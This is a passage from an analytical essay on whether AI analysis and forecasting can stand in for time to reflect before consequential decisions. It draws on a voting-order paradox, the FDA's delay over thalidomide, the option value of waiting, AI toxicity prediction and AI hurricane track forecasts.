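| Carla | Keep | Sell | Rent |

The siblings vote on two options, then put the winner against the third. Selling beats renting 2–1, keeping beats selling, and renting beats keeping, so whichever option is left out of the first vote wins. The order of the votes can therefore change the outcome even if nobody's preferences change. An AI predicting the siblings' decision would have to assume an order, and that assumption would determine its answer.

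Yudkowsky would presumably reply that the AI should act only when every reasonable way of running the reflection reaches the same conclusion. That is sensible, but it limits the method to decisions that are already fairly clear, and the minister's order might not be one of them.

There is also reason to doubt that current systems could make such predictions about a particular person. Digital twins captured only about a tenth of people's views on specific questions, and those people were answering calmly. It is presumably harder to predict what someone will think after a change of mood and several conversations.

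Even a correct prediction may not persuade the person it describes. If a program predicts, at the height of the minister's anger, an 85% chance of regretting the order by Thursday, the minister may decide that the program doesn't understand fraud. This is Yudkowsky's problem of distance, over two days. People reject forecasts that conflict with their views even when they are much calmer, as Scott Alexander did with the one about an AI treaty.

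If the department cancels the order because of the prediction, it overrides the only decision the minister has made. People sometimes accept a prediction in place of someone's decision when that person can't answer, and so doctors often ask an unconscious patient's family what the patient would have wanted. But the minister will be able to answer on Thursday, and can then defend the decision to parliament as the minister's own.

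### Agreeing to it in advance

People already make decisions while calm that limit what they can do when angry or tempted. They give their car keys to a friend before a party, and gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. In Washington and Virginia, people who worry about a future crisis can put themselves on a list that stops them from buying a gun.

A minister could similarly instruct an AI system, on a quiet day in January, to stop any order that the minister would probably withdraw after a few days' thought. The system would then be following the minister's own decision when it stopped the fraud order, however much the minister objected that morning. This also meets Akhtar's principle, because the minister chose the delay in advance.

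That answers the complaint about authority, but the predictions can still be wrong. Suppose the minister signs 100 orders a year and would withdraw 5 of them after reflection. A good system catches 4 of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. It flags about 13 or 14 orders in total, of which the minister would withdraw only 4. If the system cancelled every order it flagged, it would cancel more than twice as many good orders as bad ones.

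If the AI held the flagged orders for two nights instead, the mistakes would do much less harm. The other 86 or so orders could go ahead at once, and the minister would reconsider the flagged ones personally. One bad order would still get through. The AI would save time by predicting which decisions need a pause, but the minister would still need the usual time to calm down.

The arrangement also needs a rule for emergencies, because some of the flagged orders will be urgent and right. A minister who can lift the hold alone will do so when angry. Requiring a second person's agreement would help, provided that person isn't angry about the same news.

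## Thalidomide: evidence that arrived during a delay

A calm, well-advised minister can still make the wrong decision because a crucial fact isn't known yet. Waiting allows time for it to emerge. The best-known case in medicine is thalidomide, a sedative that an American regulator delayed approving for nearly fifteen months. During that time, doctors in other countries discovered that the drug had harmed thousands of babies.

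### The application

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 as a "non-toxic" sedative. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the company's studies were limited and none were double blind, so the doctors, the patients or both knew who was getting the drug. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Companies distributed it in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015).

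In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. In an FDA oral history, she recalls that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start for a newcomer. (The other drug they gave her was an enema, which she says she must have approved, since it went on sale.)

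The FDA then had 60 days to object to a new drug. If it didn't, even by oversight, the company could start selling the drug. But if the FDA told the company the application was incomplete, the 60 days started over, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains.

Each of the three reviewers found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and found mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so large doses might look harmless only because little of it got into their bodies. Kelsey thought that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. The FDA asked for more evidence, Merrell sent some, and the reviewers found more gaps.

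Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence. Some of his patients had developed nerve damage, with symptoms such as tingling in the feet and hands, after taking thalidomide for eight months to two years. The issue was dated 31 December, but apparently a mail strike had delayed it. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. On 25 May Kelsey wrote to him that the company seemed to have known about the nerve damage without openly disclosing it.

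The nerve damage made Kelsey ask about pregnancy. Doctors were learning that embryos and newborn babies could not break down some drugs as adults do, and she had seen this in wartime research on quinine in rabbits. She reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus, though she was not thinking of missing arms or legs.

Merrell had one study of the drug in pregnancy, which covered only the last three months. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that Merrell's director of clinical research wrote the paper, although an obstetrician was named as its author. The obstetrician had reported his results by phone, or perhaps over lunch or golf. Merrell would not run another study, but it offered to put a warning on the label.

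In September 1961 Merrell brought its own investigators to a meeting to press for approval. When someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, the investigators realised there were no data and stopped criticising the FDA. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reprints Kelsey's memo of 26 September, in which she noted that Murray still wanted a deadline so that the drug could be on sale by Christmas, the best season for sedatives.

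### The discovery in Germany

In 1960 German doctors described a new type of malformation that left babies with severely shortened or missing limbs. In 1961 doctors in many places noticed it becoming more common. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, put the rate in Hamburg at 0.17% of newborns, or about one in 590, while other malformations had not increased.

Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician, spent months questioning affected families. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that about 20% of the mothers said they had taken thalidomide. In November 1961, two families mentioned the drug on consecutive days. Lenz then asked all the parents about thalidomide specifically, and half said that the mother had taken it. One mother couldn't remember taking any at first, but then recalled that the whole family had taken a sedative after her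 father's funeral.

On 15 November Lenz told Grünenthal to withdraw the drug immediately. He admitted that he couldn't prove his case, but argued that the company should not wait for proof, because each month of sales would harm dozens more babies. In Germany, where the drug was already on sale, waiting for more evidence was more dangerous than withdrawing it. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently come to suspect the drug.

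A newspaper reported Lenz's warning on 26 November, and on 30 November Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide. According to Kelsey's FDA oral history, Merrell did not formally withdraw its American application until 8 March 1962.

### How many people the drug harmed

Thalidomide damaged more than 10,000 children worldwide. About 5,000 of them were in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. As many as 40% of babies with severe damage died in infancy, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

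The FDA traced 17 affected children in the United States. In about half of these cases, the mother had got the drug abroad. Kelsey did not claim that the agency had found every case, and the journalist Jennifer Vanderbes, who later went through its records, thinks it missed dozens. But if Americans had used the drug at the same rate as West Germans, the United States, with more than three times the population, might have had around 16,000 affected children.

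The American cases happened because the delay applied only to sales. Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials, which needed no permission. The doctors passed them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. A woman in Cincinnati took a single pill around October 1961, months after Kelsey first asked about pregnancy, and her daughter was born with shortened arms.

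The warning also spread slowly. In December 1961 Merrell wrote to only a limited number of investigators, and the other doctors with supplies did not hear from the company until February or March. The FDA didn't have a full list of these doctors until 25 April. An AI system could have sent everyone the warning in a few seconds if somebody had kept the list and wanted the warning sent.

### What analysis of the file could show

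An AI system examining Merrell's application in September 1960 could have supplied some of what Kelsey eventually learned. The table groups the main facts by where they were at the time.

| Fact | Where it was in September 1960 | Could faster analysis have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| The safety claims went beyond the evidence | In the application | Yes |
| Nobody had studied use throughout pregnancy | Missing from the application | Yes, if someone asked |
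| Long use could damage nerves | With German doctors and in German journals | Yes, with a wide enough search |
| More babies had a rare malformation | In scattered hospitals and homes | Only after someone collected the cases |
| Their mothers had taken thalidomide | Largely in the mothers' memories | No, someone had to ask them |

The nerve damage is good evidence for the claim that AI can substitute for time to reflect. A German neurologist had diagnosed it in three patients in October 1959, nearly a year before Merrell applied, and several reports appeared in German journals in 1960. Kelsey learned of it early in 1961 by chance, while browsing a British journal. An AI system that reads German could have found the reports on the first day of the review and saved about five months.

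A language model might also have raised the question of pregnancy sooner. It is not difficult to infer a possible risk to the fetus from nerve damage, and a good model would probably do so. But this would only be a suspicion. Kelsey says her objections were largely theoretical and that she was very surprised by the news from Germany. Her analysis gave the FDA a reason to wait, and the conclusive evidence of harm came from elsewhere.

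Some of that evidence had existed for years without anyone recognising it. The first known victim, a girl, was born without ears on 25 December 1956, before the drug was on general sale. Thalidomide does its typical damage between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, roughly eight months before birth, so after the launch in November 1957, affected babies would have begun to appear in the summer of 1958. An ideal investigator might have found the cause within a year, whereas Lenz found it in November 1961. Better analysis could have prevented most of the harm in Europe, but not the earliest cases, because an investigator would have needed those births as evidence.

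An experiment on rabbits could have produced the evidence even sooner, because rabbits are sensitive to thalidomide and their pregnancies last about a month. But scientists often used mice, which are less sensitive, and a researcher who had tested only mice might have been wrongly reassured. According to Vargesson, the disaster first showed scientists that species could react so differently to a drug. An AI system trained on everything published by 1960 would not have known this either. A current model would easily identify thalidomide as dangerous, but as with the spent-grain rule, it would be recalling the case rather than predicting it.

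### Learning from people who did not wait

Kelsey's delay was so informative partly because other countries had not delayed. If every regulator had held back the drug for the same reasons and nobody had run a study, no babies would have been affected, so the drug would have looked about as safe in December 1961 as it had in September 1960.

This limits what a decision-maker can expect from waiting. A minister can watch the results in neighbouring countries if they already use computers to stop payments, but one who would be the first to try it may learn little from a year's delay unless the department runs a small trial during that year.

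The American delay could also have helped the Germans. Another German investigator, H. Weicker, asked American medical centres whether they had seen more of these malformations, and only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported an increase. This should have led him to suspect a drug sold in Germany but not in the United States. But Weicker had been led to believe that Americans could buy thalidomide too, so he ruled it out. His reasoning was sound, and reasoning faster from the same false information would have led him to the same wrong conclusion sooner.

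### Putting a value on waiting

Economists have worked out when a delay of this kind is worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. Developing it removes the chance to decide differently after learning more, so they counted the loss of that chance as a reason against developing now. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that could build a factory this year or next holds something like a financial option, and building the factory uses it up. Building now therefore makes sense only if it is better than waiting, even if the factory would make money on average.

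Suppose a plan, such as selling a new drug, gains 20 if the drug is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful. Nine such plans in ten are safe. The average result of acting now is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Since 8 is more than nothing, acting now may look like the right choice. But suppose that waiting costs 5 and always reveals the truth. The decision-maker then goes ahead only with the safe plans, and the average result is

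0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13.

Waiting is better by 5 because it avoids a loss that nobody can undo. If the decision-maker could stop a harmful plan early and lose only 10, acting now would be worth 17, and there would be no reason to wait.

Assuming that waiting always reveals the truth overstates its value. If waiting reveals a harmful plan only half the time, and the decision-maker goes ahead whenever no harm has been found, waiting is worth 8, the same as acting now. The delay over thalidomide could easily have ended before the harm was known if European doctors had been a little slower to recognize it.

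The harm done by waiting also matters. It was small for thalidomide because other sleeping pills were available, though Merrell reasonably argued that people died from overdoses of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, while thalidomide overdoses were rarely fatal. Delaying a drug that treats a fatal disease could easily do more harm than any evidence found during the delay would prevent.

People who wait can also learn how to change a plan, not just whether to drop it. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, and doctors now also use it to treat a bone marrow cancer. Under the original safety programme, women taking the drug who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. A regulator could design such a programme only after learning what the danger was.

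### Adding an AI check

An AI check might provide much of this benefit without the wait. Suppose it flags 80% of harmful plans and 10% of safe ones. If 10 out of 100 plans are harmful, it flags 8 of those and 9 of the 90 safe ones.

If the decision-maker drops every flagged plan, 81 safe plans go ahead and gain 1,620 in total, while the two unflagged harmful plans lose 200. The net gain is 1,420, or 14.2 per plan, which is better than always waiting.

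Making only the flagged plans wait is better still. Waiting subtracts 5 for each of the 17 flagged plans, or 85 in total, but it reveals that nine of them are safe, and those nine add 180. The average rises to 15.15. Kelsey did roughly this with thalidomide. Her review raised an alarm, and the FDA then waited instead of rejecting the drug for good.

The results are very different if the check catches only 20% of harmful plans.

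| Policy | Average value per plan |
|---|---|
| Act now | 8 |
| Always wait | 13 |
| Check catches 80%, drop flagged plans | 14.2 |
| Check catches 80%, wait on flagged plans | 15.15 |
| Check catches 20%, drop flagged plans | 8.2 |
| Check catches 20%, wait on flagged plans | 9.45 |

If s is the share of harmful plans that the check catches, dropping flagged plans is worth 6.2 + 10s, which is better than always waiting only if s is above 68%. Making flagged plans wait is worth 7.55 + 9.5s, which is better than always waiting if s is above about 57%.

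The same numbers can be used in the rule from the beginning, that waiting is still worthwhile as long as G − A > C. Here the gain from waiting (G) is 10 and the loss from waiting (C) is 5. If the decision-maker drops flagged plans, the better check provides 6.2 of the gain at once (A). The remaining 3.8 is too little to justify making every plan wait. The worse check provides only 0.2, which leaves 9.8, so waiting is still worthwhile. Hurricane forecasts also provide part of the gain from waiting at once, and they do so reliably because forecasters have checked thousands of past predictions.

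### Why the catch rate is hard to know

Whether an AI check can replace waiting therefore depends on how often it catches the kind of harm in question. Its overall detection rate can be very misleading. Suppose a system catches 95 of 100 drugs that poison the liver and 5 of 25 drugs that harm an embryo. Overall it catches 100 of 125, or 80%, but a regulator checking a drug like thalidomide would be relying on a system that catches only 20% of drugs that harm an embryo.

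Even the overall catch rate takes a long time to establish. If a system caught 8 of the last 10 harmful plans, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. The regulator should rely on the check at some rates in that range and make every plan wait at others. If one plan in ten is harmful, collecting 10 harmful cases takes about 100 plans, and someone has to find out independently which plans were harmful.

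A system can't be tested on a new kind of harm because there are no past cases, and forecasts of rare, large losses have the same difficulty. A regulator in 1960 could have had a system with an excellent record on overdoses, liver damage and addiction, but the regulator could not have told from that record whether the system would recognise a drug that stops a fetus's arms from growing.

A decision-maker who doesn't know the catch rate can still act sensibly, for example by asking what information the check would need to detect the harm and whether anyone has collected it. For thalidomide, the information needed was a record of what happened to the babies of women who took the drug early in pregnancy. Kelsey noticed that Merrell had no such record.

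### What greater intelligence would still have to wait for

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, lists five obstacles that would hold back even an AI far more intelligent than people. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and expects such systems to speed up biology enormously, so he has little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

1. The speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to follow one another.
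2. The need for data: where nobody has made the necessary observations, more intelligence may not help.
3. Intrinsic complexity: some systems are so chaotic that tiny errors in the starting information ruin a prediction.
4. Constraints from humans: laws, trial requirements and people's reluctance to change can all slow things down.
5. Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

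With thalidomide, analysis was limited both by missing data and by how fast events unfolded in the outside world. In 1960 nobody had connected the birth defects to the drug, and a woman who took it early in pregnancy that January would not give birth until the autumn.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to see any benefit. A drug with a large effect could go through trials much faster. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one writer goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck cannot be avoided.

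The strongest part of this reply is that better analysis needs fewer observations. Lenz's questionnaires are a good example. Suppose that 5% of all pregnant women took thalidomide (an invented figure) and that an investigator talks to 20 mothers of affected babies. If 4 of them report the drug, as 20% did at first, the probability of at least that many by chance is about one in 60. An investigator who is considering dozens of foods, illnesses and medicines should expect a coincidence like that. If 10 report it, as half did when Lenz asked directly, that probability falls to about one in 90 million. Lenz got much more evidence from the same families by asking a better question.

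An AI system might have suggested that question years earlier, or found that the malformations were rare in countries without the drug. But it would still have needed some affected families to question. Better analysis can reduce the number of observations needed to detect a harm, but if nobody has any reason to predict the harm, at least some are still needed.

Detecting a rare harm can require a large trial. If a drug injures one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Analysis of a smaller trial can't reveal an injury that didn't occur in it. It might reveal an early warning sign, such as a change in the blood, but only if researchers already know that the sign is linked to the injury.

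### Where regulators accept computation

There are good reasons to want faster ways of testing drugs. After thalidomide, a 1962 US law required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to obtain patients' consent in trials. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, but others might have helped people.

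Regulators already let computation replace some tests, including some for impurities, the traces of other chemicals that manufacturing leaves in a medicine. Under ICH M7, an international guideline from 2014 that the FDA follows, a company can predict whether an impurity will damage DNA by using two kinds of software, one that applies rules written by experts and one that uses statistics from past tests. If neither predicts damage, the company usually doesn't have to test the impurity in bacteria. This works because researchers have put thousands of chemicals through the bacterial test, so they know fairly well how often the software misses a dangerous one.

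In April 2025 the FDA published a broader plan, *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*. It proposes replacing animal tests with a combination of methods, such as AI models of toxicity and laboratory tests on human cells, and aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. The plan starts with monoclonal antibodies, proteins designed to attach to one target in the body. This is sensible because animals often react to these drugs differently from people, and companies have already given many similar antibodies to patients. In December 2025 the agency proposed letting some antibody makers shorten or skip six-month tests on monkeys.

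Under the roadmap, computation would replace only some observation. Much of the proposed evidence comes from new experiments on human cells, and companies would still have to test drugs on people. Computation can best replace observation when a new drug closely resembles ones that people have already taken.

AI predictions are less reliable when scientists have less evidence. In the American government's 2014 Tox21 challenge, teams predicted how compounds would perform in twelve laboratory toxicity tests, without seeing the results. Given one toxic and one non-toxic compound chosen at random, the winning system, DeepTox, would rate the toxic one as riskier about 85% of the time on average. In *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, Ebner and colleagues (2025) repeated the original test with newer methods. DeepTox was still among the best, and they found it unclear whether the field had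 made much progress in ten years.

A system with a score of 0.85 would catch about 56% of toxic compounds, not 85%, if its risk scores for toxic and non-toxic compounds follow bell curves of equal width and it is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the non-toxic ones. That is too low to replace waiting in the worked example, where the system would need to catch 68% if the regulator drops flagged drugs, or 57% if flagged drugs wait.

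The catch rate would probably be lower for a drug unlike those the model learned from. Developers often test a model on compounds similar to its training data, and accuracy usually falls when they test it on whole families of chemicals left out of that data. The Tox21 tests also measured reactions in cultured cells, such as whether a compound activates a hormone receptor, and none measured the growth of an embryo's limbs.

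## Hurricane forecasts: computation in place of waiting

Before ordering a beach town to evacuate, an official needs some idea of where the hurricane will come ashore. Officials once learned this mainly by watching the storm approach, and by the time they were sure, it could be too late to clear the town. Forecasts now give them much of the same information days earlier, which makes hurricanes the most favourable case for the claim that computation can replace time to reflect.

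Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, is a recent example. Conventional computer models initially predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) followed the AI model closely from its first advisory, on Tuesday 6 October. The storm came ashore on Friday evening near Destin, in the western Panhandle. One good forecast could be luck, but the NHC has records going back decades.

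### How computers forecast a storm's path

A physics-based model calculates how the atmosphere will move.

1. Satellites, aircraft and other instruments measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind.
2. The model combines the measurements into a picture of the whole atmosphere at one moment.
3. Equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture give the picture a short time later. The model repeats this step until it reaches several days ahead.
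4. A program follows the storm's centre from picture to picture, which gives its track.
5. The model runs again many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts is an ensemble. If nearly all the tracks reach the same stretch of coast, forecasters can be more confident.

Running a forecast model takes a supercomputer several hours. The main American model's noon run is ready at about four o'clock, an hour after the National Hurricane Center issues its forecast, so forecasters use the run from six hours earlier and shift it to match the storm's current position.

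An AI model starts from a similar picture but learns from past weather how one picture leads to the next. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says the company trained its model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) describes the method, which moves forward six hours at a time:

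next picture = f(current picture, previous picture, random variation).

The model then uses its prediction as the new starting point and repeats the calculation to forecast up to 15 days ahead. The random variation slightly changes the model's internal settings, so each run gives a different track. DeepMind also trained four versions separately to allow for possible errors in what the model learned. During training, DeepMind scored the forecasts with a form of the CRPS, the measure that revealed language models' errors in forecasting growth that suddenly departs from its trend.

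DeepMind's AI model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute. DeepMind ran 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, which helps to show unlikely but dangerous outcomes. Physics-based models are still needed, however. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that they provided the baseline on which developers trained the AI models.

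### How far off the forecasts are

The NHC measures track error as the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions. 13News Now reports from the agency's charts that by 2020 and 2021, the average error five days ahead was about the same as the error two days ahead in the 1990s. Forecasters gained these roughly three days before the NHC began using the new AI models in June 2025, so this gain came from physics, faster computers and better observations.

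*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the NHC's results for 2025. Errors in forecasts one to three days ahead had fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. The report also compares the official Atlantic forecasts with DeepMind's average track and the leading physics-based models, using the same set of forecasts for each. Errors are in nautical miles (one nautical mile is about 1.15 miles).

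| Time ahead | NHC official | DeepMind | European physics model | American physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 221.3 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 |

Based on the table, DeepMind's forecast for 48 hours ahead was about as accurate as the official forecast for 35 hours ahead, so it gave similar accuracy with 13 fewer hours of waiting. The gain was about 9 hours at three days, less than 2 hours at four days and zero at five. These figures may understate what the model added, because NHC forecasters could use its output in their own forecasts.

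DeepMind claims a gain of more than a full day, based on tests on storms from 2023 and 2024 that compared its model with other models rather than with the NHC's forecasters. In 2025, the gain over the European physics model was 21 hours for two-day forecasts and 23 hours for three-day forecasts, which roughly supports the claim. But an official who already had the NHC forecast gained about half a day at most.

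The AI model also did better in an outside test. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) found that the AI ensemble gave better probabilities for the storm's location than the European physics-based ensemble in 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated.

Early results for 2026 look even better. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, in which DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. The figures run to 6 September and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. In the eastern Pacific, the model's five-day error was already 22% lower than the NHC's in 2025, so the improvement since then may be smaller than the 30% figure suggests. The Atlantic season was also quiet, and the NHC will probably not publish its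 own report on 2026 until spring.

### Sudden jumps and sudden strengthening

The most accurate forecast is not always the easiest to act on. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest average track error, but they jumped around while the official forecast moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. If a county orders an evacuation whenever a jumpy forecast puts it in the storm's path, people may leave only for the forecast to shift elsewhere six hours later. The NHC knowingly gives up a little accuracy to avoid this. For Isaias, though, its director said the AI models had been more consistent.

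A storm's strength is harder to forecast than its path. In 2025 the NHC's three-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed the maximum wind speed by an average of 15.8 knots (about 18 miles an hour), which is enough to put a storm in the wrong category. The average over the previous five years was 10.9 knots. The 2025 storms were unusually difficult to forecast, and the error of a simple statistical baseline rose even more. Cangialosi and colleagues compared DeepMind's three-day forecasts with the NHC's for the same cases and found an average error of 14.6 knots for both.

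Many of the largest forecast errors come from rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day. Before Hurricane Erick hit southern Mexico in 2025, the NHC underestimated how much it would strengthen. But the agency gave almost three days' notice that Hurricane Melissa would hit Jamaica at Category 5, the highest category (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*). Much of the forecasters' confidence in that prediction came from DeepMind's model.

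Skill at one kind of forecast does not guarantee skill at another, even for the same storm. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AI model from the European weather centre (ECMWF) was excellent at predicting storms' tracks in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting their intensity. The centre found the fault because it could compare the forecasts with measured winds. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports a fix that cut the intensity error to about a third on data from 2025.

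### When to order an evacuation

An official deciding whether to order an evacuation has to weigh the danger of leaving people in place against the burden of moving them unnecessarily. The example below uses real forecast errors, but the other numbers are invented.

A hurricane will hit one county on a long coast, where each county is 50 nautical miles wide. Evacuating a county takes 18 hours. Winds strong enough to close the bridges arrive 12 hours before the storm's centre, so the evacuation order must come at least 30 hours before landfall. A careful official would give it 36 hours ahead to allow some margin.

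Clearing a county costs $12 million in lost business and travel. If the storm hits a county that nobody has cleared, the additional harm is $200 million. It is therefore worth clearing every county whose chance of a hit is above

12 / 200 = 6%.

The NHC shows the uncertainty in a forecast with circles sized to contain two-thirds of its errors over the previous five years. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the 2026 Atlantic circles give these results.

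| Time before landfall | Radius of circle (nautical miles) | Chance of a hit on the county at the centre of the forecast | Counties to clear | Cost of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 200 | 15% | 7 | $84 million |
| 3 days | 95 | 30% | 5 | $60 million |
| 36 hours | 49 | 55% | 3 | $36 million |

Only one county will be hit, so an order at three days means four false alarms and an order at 36 hours means two. Waiting from three days to 36 hours saves $24 million. Waiting until 24 hours would save nothing more, because three counties would still be above 6%, and it would leave only 12 hours for an 18-hour evacuation. The best policy is to order as late as the clearance time safely allows. (The cost of a false alarm would be higher if people who had left for nothing ignored the next order.)

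Better forecasts make this decision much easier. In the 1990s, when two-day forecasts were about as uncertain as five-day forecasts are now, an official two days ahead would have had to clear about seven counties, compared with three today. A further gain of half a day, like DeepMind's in 2025, would make a 48-hour forecast about as accurate as the NHC's 36-hour forecast is now. This would help most in a county that takes 30 hours to clear. Population growth may offset some of the gain. KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) quotes the researcher Kate Musgrave as saying that more crowded coasts need "more and more time to get people out of the way".

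The orders for Isaias fit this pattern. Forecasts had pointed towards the Panhandle since Tuesday. MundoNow's *Tropical Storm Isaias Activates Evacuations in the Gulf* (2026) reports that the mandatory evacuation order for coastal Okaloosa County, including parts of Destin, took effect at noon on Thursday. The county had asked visitors to leave by Wednesday evening. Isaias made landfall about 32 hours after the order took effect, at about 8:30 p.m. on Friday, according to The Rio Times' *Atlantic Season Ends With Just 1 Hurricane* (2026).

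Nearby Franklin County ordered everyone to leave by Friday morning and planned to close its bridges once sustained winds reached 45 miles an hour, according to WTXL's *Franklin County orders mandatory evacuation ahead of Isaias* (2026). ABC Audio's *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) reports that Florida ordered evacuations in seven counties in all. Not all the orders away from Destin were false alarms, because a hurricane can flood the coast far from its centre.

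Computation therefore shortened the wait but did not end it. Officials still watched the storm for about two days after the first advisory, while aircraft flew into it and the forecasts improved. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track forecasts were more accurate when American coastal watches and warnings were in effect, and they believe this is because of the extra observations made at those times, including those from aircraft.

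### Why forecasts can replace so much of the watching

Hurricanes meet four conditions that make it reasonable to rely on a forecast.

1. The same kind of event recurs. DeepMind's model could learn from thousands of storms, and the NHC made 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 alone.
2. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right. The longest of these forecasts covers five days.
3. The storm does not react to the forecast. People do, by leaving, but this doesn't move the storm.
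4. The error at each range is public. The National Hurricane Center (2026) offers a file of its individual forecast errors going back to 1970.

The third condition also avoids the forecasting problem in the AI pause law example. An evacuation order doesn't affect where the hurricane goes, so the official needs only an ordinary forecast of the storm, not a causal one. Forecasters can also check that forecast whatever the official decides, whereas they can't check a forecast of a plan's effects if the government drops the plan.

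Forecasters can use a model without knowing how it works if it has a good public record. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that he doesn't know why DeepMind's model gets the right answer, and that this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable. They can still use it because they know how often it has been wrong and by how much. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the NHC tested its AI tools with its partners before relying on them.

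Even under these conditions, forecasts may not keep improving. McNoldy (2026) thinks there is a case that track forecasts, and perhaps intensity forecasts, are nearing the limit of what anyone can predict. DeepMind's results suggest that forecasts could still improve somewhat, at least those made two or three days ahead.

### Policies, military orders and automated projects

Some government policies come fairly close to meeting the four conditions. If a department raises the same charge every April, it can compare each year's forecast of late payments with what happened and publish the error. The minister's order to stop payments, by contrast, has no precedent. The department could count the stopped payments by Friday, but evictions might take months to appear. Claimants would also react, by correcting their addresses or going to court. A good record of forecasting political events would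 help little, because it covers many unrelated questions, few of which resemble the order.

With a military order, the answer depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. Air forces have bombed many bridges, and a photograph can show the same day whether a bomb hit one, so forecasts of that result could earn trust much as hurricane forecasts do. It is harder to forecast whether bombing will make a government give in. In 1964 that question had few close precedents and took years to answer, and the people playing North Vietnam in the war game changed their tactics as the bombing went on. An enemy who learns of a forecast can deliberately make it wrong. Armies therefore have good reasons to keep their forecasts secret, though they could keep honest records for their own use.

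A large automated project may meet all four conditions in one part and none in another. Suppose AI agents are moving a benefits agency's records to a new system. They copy millions of similar records, software checks each copy within seconds, the records don't react, and the agency can log every error. After a trial on a few thousand records, there is little reason to make the agents wait before copying the rest. But the agency also plans to switch off the old system and close the local offices that use it. The agency has never done this before, it may not find out for months who has lost access to their payments, and closing the offices removes the clerks those people would have complained to. The agency could let the copying finish overnight and still keep the old system and the offices open for a few months.
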